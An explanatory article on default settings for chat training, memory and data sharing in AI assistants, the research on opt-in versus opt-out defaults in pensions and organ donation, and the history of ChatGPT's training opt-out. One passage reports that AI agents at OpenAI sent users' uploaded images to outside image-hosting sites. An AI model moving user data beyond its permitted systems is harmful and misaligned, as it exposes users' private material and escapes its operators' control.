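# Default settings for chat training, memory and data sharing in AI assistants

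## What the settings control

An AI assistant is a program that responds in ordinary language to what a person types, says or uploads. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, note from research on real conversations that people use these assistants for help with spreadsheets and cover letters, but also with their symptoms, debts and marriages.

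What happens to a conversation with an AI assistant depends on the company that runs the assistant, and partly on the user's account settings. Each setting has a default, which applies unless the user changes it. The company therefore chooses the privacy settings for anyone who never opens the settings menu.

### One conversation, six uses

Suppose somebody on ChatGPT's free plan asks one evening about a rash and uploads a photograph of it.

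OpenAI keeps the chat in the account's history until the user deletes it. It then removes the chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the chat from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Retention is the length of time a company keeps a conversation, and it applies whether or not the company uses the conversation for training.

People may also read the exchange, a practice known as human review. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors open conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users and fix product faults, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these purposes.

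Training on conversations means using people's chats to build or adjust later models. Memory carries information from one conversation into later ones, so an answer about soap in March may take account of a rash the user mentioned in November. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A connected app is an outside service that the assistant may read or act in. If the person with the rash connects a mailbox and has the assistant email a dermatologist, details from the chat pass to the mail service. Data also flows the other way, since the assistant gains access to far more than the user typed into the chat. Mireshghallah and Li object that such permissions let chatbots and outside services exchange data without clear boundaries.

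ChatGPT users on the Free and low-cost Go plans see ads in some countries. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes a system that matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to past chats.

Most of these uses have their own controls. If the person with the rash turns off the training switch, which OpenAI labels "Improve the model for everyone", the chat stays in the history and memory keeps working, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Ads have separate controls, and even with personalisation off, OpenAI still picks ads based on the content of the current chat. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it, so the user has to delete those separately, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

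OpenAI has separate training switches for voice mode and for material from the programmer's working environment in Codex, its coding agent. A temporary chat is the closest thing to a single off switch, since it leaves nothing in the history, creates no memories and isn't used for training. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and the user has to decide at the start whether the chat may draw on existing memories. In Google's Gemini, by contrast, one switch controls both saved history and training.

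### Opt-in, opt-out and forced choice

An opt-in setting stays off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out setting stays on until the user turns it off. A forced choice requires the user to answer before continuing, but it can still favor one option. For example, if an installer shows a box already ticked, users who click "Next" in a hurry accept the ticked option.

OpenAI uses ordinary ChatGPT conversations for training unless users opt out. Sharing data from business accounts is opt-in, and OpenAI says organisations can turn it on in their data controls. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that, in its advertising rollout, OpenAI asks users before personalising ads. This is a forced choice if users cannot dismiss the question.

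Writers use the same terms for opposite arrangements. Mireshghallah and Li use "default opt-in setting" for training that runs unless the user objects, meaning that the company has opted the user in. Most people would call that opt-out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes organisations as "opted out of data-sharing by default", which is an opt-in setting. The reliable way to tell the two apart is to check what happens if the user does nothing.

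### From a chat to a training set

Suppose the person with the rash has left the training switch on.

A chat is eligible for training if it comes from a personal account with the training setting on and is not a temporary chat. Rating an answer with a thumbs up or down can make the whole conversation eligible even if the user has opted out. Prompts, answers, images and files can all be used. An eligible chat is not necessarily selected, however, and OpenAI (2025) does not state in its public outline of privacy measures what share of eligible chats it uses or how it chooses them.

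OpenAI then separates the chat from the account that produced it and filters out identifying information. Privacy Filter, a small language model the company has released, gives some idea of what this filtering can do. It labels eight kinds of personal detail, including names, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. In OpenAI's sample, someone named Maya Chen writes to a colleague about a product launch. Labels replace both names, the launch date, a file number, the email address and the phone number, and the rest of the message is unchanged. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of the tool in its own privacy work, but it does not state that every conversation used for training passes through it.

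On a standard benchmark the filter caught 98 percent of the personal details, which means it missed one in fifty. It may do worse on real chats, since OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and that its performance varies across languages and naming conventions. A larger gap is that a person's story can identify them even without a name. "I'm the only vet on the island and my husband has just left" contains nothing in the filter's eight categories. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that a chat tends to reveal the circumstances around a sensitive fact as well as the fact itself, such as how somebody caught a disease.

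Human reviewers may also see the chat. Typically a reviewer rates an answer, picks the better of two or writes an improved one. Google's and OpenAI's policies both mention human review for training, and both companies tell users not to enter personal information they would not want others to see. It is unclear whether reviewers see the text before or after filtering. King and colleagues could not tell from any company's policies when, or whether, it unlinks chats from users' identities. Press reports suggest that filtering sometimes comes late or fails. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said they saw private details, including real names. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations (relayed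 by Tom's Guide in *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI's help page allows for this, though probably few users have read it.

The remaining data goes into training, which has two broad stages. In pre-training, OpenAI trains a new model on a vast amount of text, mostly from public sources and data partnerships. In post-training, it adjusts the model with much smaller sets of examples and human judgements, often through fine-tuning, so that the model answers usefully and declines certain requests. According to OpenAI's outline, the company uses feedback in post-training if users' settings allow it. The stage at which data is used affects the risk that a model repeats what it has learned.

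### Why a trained model cannot give the data back

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Training shows it a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. In symbols, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; x_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before the step, $x_t$ for the text, $L$ for the prediction error, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ for a small step size. (In practice each step averages over a batch of texts.)

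The chat about the rash is one $x_t$ among an enormous number. It slightly changes all the parameters and leaves no file that anyone could find and delete. The company can't simply reverse the step, because every later step started from parameters that the chat had already changed. The only exact remedy is to retrain without the chat, which costs nearly as much as the original training. King and colleagues call it practically impossible to isolate the effect of a single piece of training data. In three cases of companies that trained AI systems on personal information, the US Federal Trade Commission accordingly ordered them to delete the algorithms along with the data.

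When a ChatGPT user opts out, OpenAI does not train on their new conversations, but it does not promise to remove what its models have already learned from old ones.

Whether training on chats harms the user depends largely on whether the model can reproduce what it learned. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call outputting a stored passage regurgitation. Mireshghallah and Li think this danger is overrated for pre-training data, because models see most of that text only once or a few times, in large and varied batches. They cite research that finds little risk for text that appeared fewer than four times, and a private chat normally exists only once. This fits OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, which acknowledges that answers sometimes contain personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet.

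The same two researchers think fine-tuning is more conducive to memorisation, because the datasets are smaller, the model passes over them more often, and no later training dilutes them. User data commonly goes in at this stage, so the reassuring results mostly concern pre-training, where chats play a small part. OpenAI trains its models not to repeat training data, but King and colleagues point out that attackers have repeatedly got round such safeguards. Outsiders can hardly measure how often models memorise real chats, because they do not know which chats were used in training. Any single conversation probably faces a low risk, though a higher one than the work on pre-training implies.

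A more mundane danger is that the stored copy leaks without a model having memorised it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The company identified 53 cases in which images that users had put into ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites, behind unlisted links. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from people whose data was eligible for training because they had not opted out. For these users, the training switch determined whether their pictures were eligible for those systems.

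The switch does not protect chats against a breach of ordinary storage. In January 2025 security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat history.

### Personal accounts and business accounts

Consumer accounts, free or paid, belong to individuals, while business accounts fall under an organisation's contract. OpenAI trains by default on conversations from Free, Plus and Pro accounts. It does not train by default on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on what developers send through its API, which lets other programs use its models. When OpenAI disclosed the leaked images, it stressed that business data would have been included only if an administrator had opted in.

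A Pro subscriber has the same training default as somebody on the free plan, although Mireshghallah and Li cite interviews and other research in which users wrongly assumed that a paid subscription guaranteed data security. Business customers probably get different defaults because they have more bargaining power. A bank's lawyers will not sign a contract that lets a supplier train on the bank's documents, while an individual has no lawyer and no contract to negotiate.

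The defaults depend on the account, whatever the content. An employee who pastes a confidential plan into a personal account puts it under consumer defaults. Staff at Samsung have leaked proprietary data through ChatGPT. Business accounts give the employee less control, because the organisation can set retention and memory for everyone, and an employee who wants to get a copy of the data or delete the account generally has to ask the workspace owner.

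### The Stanford comparison of privacy policies

The split appears across the industry in a study by King and colleagues at Stanford University, the most systematic comparison of these policies for American companies. The team studied the consumer chatbots of six developers that together have, by some estimates, nearly 90 percent of the US market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to sub-policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect what new users see, which brought the total to 28 documents. They coded these by hand, mainly against the principles of the California Consumer Privacy Act, the strongest American state privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

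| Practice, as the policies present it | Amazon (Nova) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) | Microsoft (Copilot) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
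| Personalises from chat data | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six companies in the paper appear to train on users' chats by default. For Amazon, the evidence is a notice in the Nova interface that Amazon may review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Amazon's written policies did not address the question, so its entry is "not specified". Anthropic's entry is "yes" only because of a change it announced in August 2025, shortly before the paper appeared. In May, its policy still made training opt-in.

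Some of the other findings need care. The paper's table lists a way to opt out for Google, but the text groups Google with Meta as offering no clear route. The paper also concludes that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google had a stated policy of training on teenagers' chats if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the conclusion is inferred from the fact that they admitted users from thirteen and their policies made no exception for teenagers, though the paper's own table records no Amazon accounts for that age group. The study covers only what companies disclose, so it cannot show what they do. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal detail from chats before training.

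It is harder to dispute that the companies' disclosures are scattered across documents. OpenAI described its practices in six documents, and for nearly every company the sub-policies contained information missing from the main policy. If trained researchers found it hard to work out what a setting does, an ordinary user is unlikely to manage it.

The central result still held in the autumn of 2026, when *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. Other practices have changed, at least at OpenAI. ChatGPT now carries advertising, a use of conversations that the Stanford table does not cover. Parents can now limit whether a teenager can change the training setting, whereas in 2025 the researchers had found nothing specific about teenagers' data. In May 2025, as part of a lawsuit by The New York Times,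 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats even if users had deleted them. OpenAI's help page now gives 30 days as the rule for deleted chats, with exceptions for legal and security needs.

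## What defaults do to people's choices: savings plans and organ donation

A company that turns on chat training by default can expect many users never to change the setting. Behavioural researchers measured how often people keep a default long before chatbots existed, most famously for pensions and organ donation. Writers on opt-in and opt-out still quote those figures, often without mentioning the conditions under which they were measured.

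### Automatic enrolment at one American company

A 401(k) is a retirement savings plan run by an American employer. Workers pay in part of their salary before income tax, and many employers add money. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied the plan of a large health care and insurance company that changed its default on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator to join, choose a contribution of up to 15 percent of pay, and divide it among nine funds. After that date, the company enrolled new employees automatically. Unless they declined or chose something else, it put 3 percent of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk fund that holds short-term debt. As before, once employees had a year's service, the company added 50 cents for each dollar they paid in, up to 6 percent of pay.

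Participation in savings plans rises with time in the job, so Madrian and Shea compared two groups of employees when each had 3 to 15 months' service. Among those who started in the year before automatic enrolment began, 37 percent were in the plan, compared with 86 percent of those who started in the year after.

On the same day, the company also dropped a one-year wait before employees could join, which by itself might have raised participation. To check, the researchers compared two groups of employees with 15 to 27 months' service, all of whom had to sign up for themselves. Participation was 48.7 percent in the group that had waited the full year and 49.4 percent in the group that had been allowed to join sooner, so the wait made almost no difference.

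The 37 percent figure still somewhat overstates the default's effect, because it was measured on 30 June 1998, when those employees had been free to join for only three months. A year later, 49 percent had joined. Hardly anyone left the plan after the first month of automatic enrolment, so the gap between the two groups probably shrank from 49 points to about 37. Before the change, 61 percent of all eligible staff took part, including long-serving employees, and Madrian and Shea put the long-run effect at 25 points. The estimates differ because people who have to sign up often do so later. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers who started before automatic enrolment rising from about 25 percent in the first month to about 80 percent by month 20.

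### Counting the default followers

The default effect is the share of people enrolled under opt-out minus the share enrolled under opt-in:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{in}} = 86 - 37 = 49 \text{ percentage points}$$

The employees fall into three groups: those who enrol whatever the default is (a share $A$), those who refuse whatever it is ($N$), and those who follow the default ($D$). Under opt-in, only the first group enrols, so $p_{\text{in}} = A$. Under opt-out, the default followers enrol too, so $p_{\text{out}} = A + D$. The 49-point difference is therefore $D$. At this company, 37 percent would have enrolled under either default, 14 percent would have stayed out under either, and 49 percent followed the default.

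This estimate assumes that nobody acts against the default, by joining when left to sign up but leaving when enrolled automatically. Someone who takes automatic enrolment for a trick might do that, and Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019) that some opt-out defaults have lowered take-up. If $F$ is the share of these people, then $p_{\text{in}} = A + F$ while $p_{\text{out}}$ is still $A + D$, so $D = 49 + F$. They would all be among the 14 percent outside the plan under opt-out, so $F$ cannot be more than 14. Followers therefore made up between 49 and 63 percent of the staff, probably near the bottom of that range.

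The split also assumes that the two years' recruits were alike, and they were roughly similar in age at hiring, ethnicity, region and pay. It shows where people ended up but not why. Someone who followed the default may have thrown the letter away unread, or may have read it and agreed.

The share of people whose choice depended on the default was largest among those least likely to join on their own. Participation rose from 43 percent under opt-in to 88 percent under automatic enrolment among white employees, a default effect of 45 points, and from 22 to 81 percent among black employees, an effect of 59 points. Across pay groups, participation ranged from 13 to 68 percent under opt-in and from 80 to 95 percent under automatic enrolment.

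The 3 percent default also led some people to save less. Before the change, the most common contribution was 6 percent of pay, the most the employer would match, and only about one participant in ten chose 3 percent. Afterwards, 76 percent of participants in the new group contributed 3 percent. If the default had only added people who would otherwise have stayed out, 52.9 percent of all new employees would have contributed 3 percent (48.5 percent who would have stayed out, plus 4.4 percent who would have chosen that rate anyway). The actual figure was 65.1 percent. The additional 12.2 percent of new employees would have joined without the default and, mostly, saved more. They make up about a third of the 37 percent who would have enrolled anyway.

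As a result, the average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay. Averaged over all employees, contributions were 2.7 percent of pay under opt-in and 3.8 percent under opt-out, so a 49-percentage-point rise in enrolment raised saving by about one percent of pay.

### Organ donation: an experiment and a chart

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein made a similar comparison for organ donation. In an online experiment, they asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state. In one version, residents were not donors unless they signed up, and in another they were donors unless they opted out. Participants could confirm or change the default. A third version had no default and required a choice. The share who ended up as donors was 42 percent under opt-in, 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent under the forced choice.

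The default effect is 40 points, and the same split as before gives 42 percent who donate either way, 18 percent who refuse either way and 40 percent who follow the default. Unlike the retirement data, these data include a forced choice with no default, in which 79 percent said yes. Nearly all the followers (37 of the 40 points) therefore seem to have been willing donors whom the opt-in default kept out. If only about 42 percent had said yes in the forced choice, the same 40-point effect would have meant that opt-out was enrolling people who would rather not be donors. We can't distinguish these cases from the size of the default effect alone.

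With perhaps 54 people in each version, the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from the low twenties to the high fifties, not just 40 points. The answers also had no effect on whether anyone's organs would be donated.

Johnson and Goldstein's country comparison became far more famous than their experiment. They estimated the share of each country's population that counted as consenting to donate. In opt-in countries, the share was 4 percent in Denmark, 12 in Germany, 17 in the United Kingdom and 28 in the Netherlands. In opt-out countries, it was 86 percent in Sweden, 98 in Belgium and above 99 in Austria, France, Hungary, Poland and Portugal. The two groups differ by about 82 points on average, and even the closest pair, the Netherlands and Sweden, are 58 points apart. The Dutch government had mailed more than 12 million letters, in a country of under 16 million people, to get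 its citizens to register.

The gap in the chart is twice the gap in the experiment. Johnson and Goldstein point to the effort of changing, since real citizens had to fill in forms, phone or write, while the participants only had to click. That is plausible, but the chart also counts two different things. For Germany it counts people who had signed up as donors, and for Austria it counts everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. If nobody in either country ever did anything, the chart would read 0% for Germany and 100% for Austria, so it mostly shows that few people act under either rule.

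Readers have often read too much into the organ donation chart. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, collects examples, including the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who described the chart as showing the percentage of people willing to donate. *Nudging to donate organs* also points out that a higher count under opt-out does not mean that the population is more willing.

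### Why people stay with the default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort. People may read it as advice from whoever set it, which the literature calls endorsement. They may also treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss (endowment). In most real cases all three operate together and are hard to separate.

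In the organ donation experiment, people could change the default answer with a single click, yet the default still made a 40-point difference, so the effort of forms and phone calls can't fully explain the effect. Deciding also takes effort, even when acting on the decision is easy. Madrian and Shea believe that the difficulty of choosing among fifteen contribution rates and nine funds led employees to put off joining the savings plan, and that this was the main reason so few joined under the old rules. Their evidence is that among employees who had to sign up, participation rose steadily with length of service, as it would if they were postponing the decision. Among those enrolled automatically, about 15 percent left in the first month, and participation then barely changed. If many had been putting off leaving, participation would have kept falling.

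Keeping the 3 percent rate and the money market fund looks more like delay. Over 15 months, the share of participants who kept both settings dropped from 92 to 57 percent. To change them, participants had to work out what they wanted instead, while declining the plan took one decision.

Some evidence that people read defaults as advice comes from employees to whom the default never applied. The company automatically enrolled only new recruits, so longer-serving staff still had to fill in the form and pick their own funds. Those who joined the plan after April 1998 were much more likely to pick the money market fund, the default for new recruits, than colleagues who had joined earlier. Choosing it saved them no effort, and they didn't own it yet, so choosing another fund didn't mean giving anything up. They seem to have taken the company's choice for new recruits as a tip, though people who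 put off joining for years may also be more cautious investors to begin with, and the comparison can't exclude that. If people read defaults as advice, defaults should also have less influence on those who distrust whoever set them, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers that found this.

In the cleanest test of endowment, Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel, also cited in that paper, changed only a label. They arbitrarily called one policy option the status quo, and people liked it more as a result. Most field cases don't separate the explanations as clearly. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between full rights to sue after an accident and a cheaper insurance policy with restricted rights. New Jersey made the restricted policy the default, and 20 percent of policies carried full rights. Pennsylvania made full rights the default, and 75 percent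 of policies carried them. Any of the three explanations could account for this 55-point difference.

### How large the effect is on average

To pool studies that measured different things, researchers express each result as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. For a yes-or-no choice the usual conversion is

$$d = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{out}}} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{in}}}$$

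The retirement plan's 37 and 86 percent give a $d$ of 1.07, and the organ experiment's 42 and 82 percent give 0.86.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, with 73,675 participants, and found an average $d$ of 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the average default effect was 27 percentage points. The effects in both textbook cases are well above that average, which is probably part of why they became textbook cases. Results varied widely, with opt-out clearly raising take-up in 46 comparisons, making no clear difference in ten and lowering take-up in two.

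Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. The researchers guess that this is because people hold weaker preferences about what they buy. To test the mechanisms, they had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design would bring in endorsement, endowment and ease. Effects were about 0.32 larger for each point of endorsement on a scale from 0 to 2, and about 0.31 larger where endowment was present. Ease made no difference, but the studies hardly varied it, so this result doesn't show that effort is unimportant. Real institutions do vary the effort required. Chile at first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

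An average of published studies tends to be too high if journals prefer striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this publication bias and found, if anything, the reverse. They estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding estimated values for them raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution about this result because the effects vary so much from study to study.

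Three years later the same worry led to a public dispute over nudges, a wider category that covers any change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) had pooled 447 effects and reported an average $d$ of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method averages many statistical models, giving more weight to those that predict the data better. Some of the models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published, and others use the tendency of small, imprecise studies to report bigger effects.

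| Type of nudge | Original average | After correction | After correction, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance (reminders, for example) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure (includes defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The letter's title fits the information group well, where the data favored an average effect of zero by 34 to 1. It fits defaults much less well, because they belong to the structure group, where the odds were about even. With only the most precise result from each study, the odds were three to one in favor of a real effect, and the corrected estimate could lie anywhere from zero to about 0.49. The structure group also includes other ways of arranging options, so it can't give a figure for defaults alone.

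Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Daniel Goldstein of the organ donation study, also disputed the 0.43 average in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. The research-methods blog Data Colada objected to both sides, arguing that an average over such different interventions is meaningless. Maier's team agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation is important, and they had already acknowledged in their letter that some nudges might work.

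The argument was still going in September 2026. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the observed effects are positive. It argues that the corrected models get an average near zero only by assuming that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. A lopsided distribution, in which many nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot, would produce the same data without those missing results. The article also calculates that, even in the critics' own models, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44.

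The point about the bell curve seems right, but these last averages show less than they appear to. The upper half of any bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 averages 0.4. The figures show that nudges vary a great deal, but they would be useful only to somebody who knew in advance which nudges belong in the upper half.

Other recent syntheses support the sceptics' view of the overall average. In *Signal vs. Noise*, Stehlík (2025) describes a pooled analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The small positive average became indistinguishable from zero after correction. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change climate-related behaviour without payment.

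The uncertainty about defaults is mostly about the size of their effect. Statistical corrections for selective publishing do not lower the 86 percent in a company's payroll records to 37 percent. But selection can still affect which companies and countries become well known, so 27 points is probably too high for a default picked at random, and nobody has a good estimate of how much too high.

### Whether enrolment becomes savings and registration becomes transplants

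*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked retirement savings for longer than earlier studies had. It corrects a case for automatic enrolment that Choi and Laibson had themselves helped to build, with Madrian. The study covered nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions (escalation), or both, between 2005 and 2011. It compared 62,430 employees who started in the year after each change with 55,937 who started in the year before.

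For each employee they rebuilt a retirement balance month by month:

$$b_t = 1.05^{1/12}\, b_{t-1} + \frac{c_t\,(1 + m_t v)}{12}$$

Here $b_t$ is the balance as a share of annual salary, $c_t$ the contribution rate, $m_t$ the employer's match, and $v$ the part of the match that the employee keeps after leaving the job. The constant 5 percent return removes the effect of stock market swings. They then subtracted cash withdrawals and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have left the same balance.

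Extrapolating from the first year, as was common in early work, suggests that automatic enrolment raises saving by 2.6 percent of income. The gain was 0.6 percent when everything was counted. Employees without automatic enrolment raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap. Many people changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep the employer's money, and workers who left cashed out 42 percent of their balances. Far fewer employees accepted automatic increases in their contributions than researchers had believed. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85 percent, mostly by counting who had opted out before the first increase was due. In a sample of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third.

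Nine firms is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who change jobs behave the same way at their next one. But larger data sets show similar leaks. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60 percent of people accept escalation. Applying that higher rate to the nine firms adds only 0.4 points to the gain at those with escalation.

Escalation probably fares worse than enrolment because it visibly reduces pay every year, giving people who mind a new reason to act each time. Preferences also mattered in the earlier study. Among employees earning less than $20,000 a year, 74 percent kept every default setting, compared with 30 percent of those earning $70,000 to $79,000, for whom the tax relief and the match were worth more. Defaults have the largest and longest effects on people who don't much care or are never prompted to reconsider.

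Registering as an organ donor likewise often doesn't lead to a donation, because few people die in circumstances that allow a transplant, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to carry one out. Johnson and Goldstein therefore also compared actual donations from 1991 to 2001, allowing for differences in education, religion and medical infrastructure. Opt-out countries had 16.4 deceased donors per million people, 16 percent more than the 14.1 in opt-in countries, while their consent rates were about six times as high. The 2019 review *Does changing defaults save lives* treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health care that makes transplants possible.

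Countries with different defaults also differ in other ways that could affect donation. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) instead compares how donor rates changed in six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and in 18 countries that kept opt-in. Relative to the opt-in countries, deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent, and this drop was significant. Together, the changes amount to a small loss that was not significant.

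The researchers think people who hear about opt-out conclude that the organ shortage is over. They surveyed Germans, who live under opt-in, and Austrians, who live under opt-out. The Austrians were less willing to give an organ to a friend or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to a close relative.

The 29 percent figure needs a caveat. Living donation fell in all six countries, but when each country is analyzed separately, the fall is statistically clear only in England, the Netherlands and Scotland. Those three switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals more in some countries than in others. England's estimate for deceased donors also fell, which is hard to attribute to presumed consent. Wales switched in 2015, before the pandemic, and gained 4.92 deceased donors per million while losing perhaps 3.64 living ones. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living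 organ donations?*, another cross-country study, describes the existing evidence on opt-out as mixed. In all six countries, the law at first let relatives refuse donation even if the person had never objected.

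## ChatGPT: training on by default, with a switch

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and this default has hardly changed since the chatbot's first months. The ways to opt out have changed several times, and for a year the easiest one required users to give up their chat history.

### From a form to a switch

In its terms of use of 14 March, OpenAI (2023) reserved the right to use what people typed into ChatGPT, and the answers they got, to develop its services. People could opt out through an online form, but OpenAI warned that doing so might in some cases make the service less able to meet their particular needs. Some users found the form cumbersome, according to *OpenAI eases procedure to opt out of inputs being used for training*, a note by the law firm Proskauer on the change that followed.

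The same terms exempted the API, which OpenAI had moved from opt-out to opt-in two weeks earlier. Gizmodo Australia (2023) reported that OpenAI might have used API data it received before 1 March to improve its models unless the customer had opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists the new rule among changes made after six months of feedback from API customers, along with a default limit of 30 days on keeping their data. People chatting on the website were still opted in by default and had to use the form to opt out.

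ChatGPT got its first training switch on 25 April 2023, the date given in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). Users who turned off their chat history also stopped OpenAI from training on the conversations they started afterwards. In OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, the company promised to keep those conversations for 30 days, to review them only when it needed to monitor for abuse, and then to delete them. OpenAI was responding to large companies that had banned staff from entering corporate data, and to European data protection authorities, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt out and becomes more business friendly*. (Italy's authority had opened a case against the company a few weeks before.)

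The default did not change. The June version of OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) still allowed the company to train ChatGPT's models on people's content and pointed to instructions for opting out.

### Why tying training to history mattered

The 2023 switch turned chat history and training on or off together. It had no setting for someone who wanted to reread last week's chat about a dispute with their landlord but didn't want OpenAI to train on it.

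Suppose a person minds training by an amount $t$, values chat history at $h$, and puts the effort of finding and flipping a switch at $c$, all on the same scale. With a switch for training alone, they opt out if $t > c$. With the tied switch, they opt out only if

$$t > c + h$$

Everyone whose objection lies between $c$ and $c + h$ stays in the training pool, although they would have opted out if they could have kept their history. This group grows as people value their history more. Heavy users probably value it most, and they also have the most conversations to protect. Counting the switches left on would therefore have overstated the number of willing contributors.

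OpenAI didn't technically need to tie chat history to training, because the old form still worked and let people refuse training without losing their history. For someone who knew about the form, the $h$ dropped out and only the effort remained, but probably few people did. Beebom, in *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*, describes this route as hidden in OpenAI's documentation and accuses the company of punishing users, in a sense, for choosing privacy. Li (2025), in *ChatGPT forces users to compromise on privacy*, objects that the opt-out interface unnecessarily links privacy to reduced functionality, and that the more flexible control is hard to find. Li's note is dated September 2025, well over a year after OpenAI separated history from training, so the first objection fits the old switch better than the present one.

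On 30 April 2024, OpenAI introduced a separate switch for training, "Improve the model for everyone". It was available to Free and Plus users on the web first and on phones later. People who had already opted out stayed opted out, according to the announcement quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*.

When users turned off training with the 2023 switch, OpenAI also deleted their new chats after 30 days. Today, the chats of users who turn off training stay in their history until they delete them. Temporary chats are excluded from training and deleted after 30 days, but users have to choose that option for each conversation.

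### The setting in late 2026

OpenAI still says on its data controls help page that data sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, while business accounts remain opt-in. That sentence omits Go, but Go falls under the company's general rule that it may train on content from services for individuals.

Users can opt out of training by turning off the switch or by submitting a "do not train on my content" request through OpenAI's privacy portal. In September 2026 the developer Edoardo Contente argued in a widely shared thread that having two routes made it look as if OpenAI could train on people's data even after they had turned the switch off. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called that "flatly false" and replied that either route is enough by itself. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, describes the exchange.

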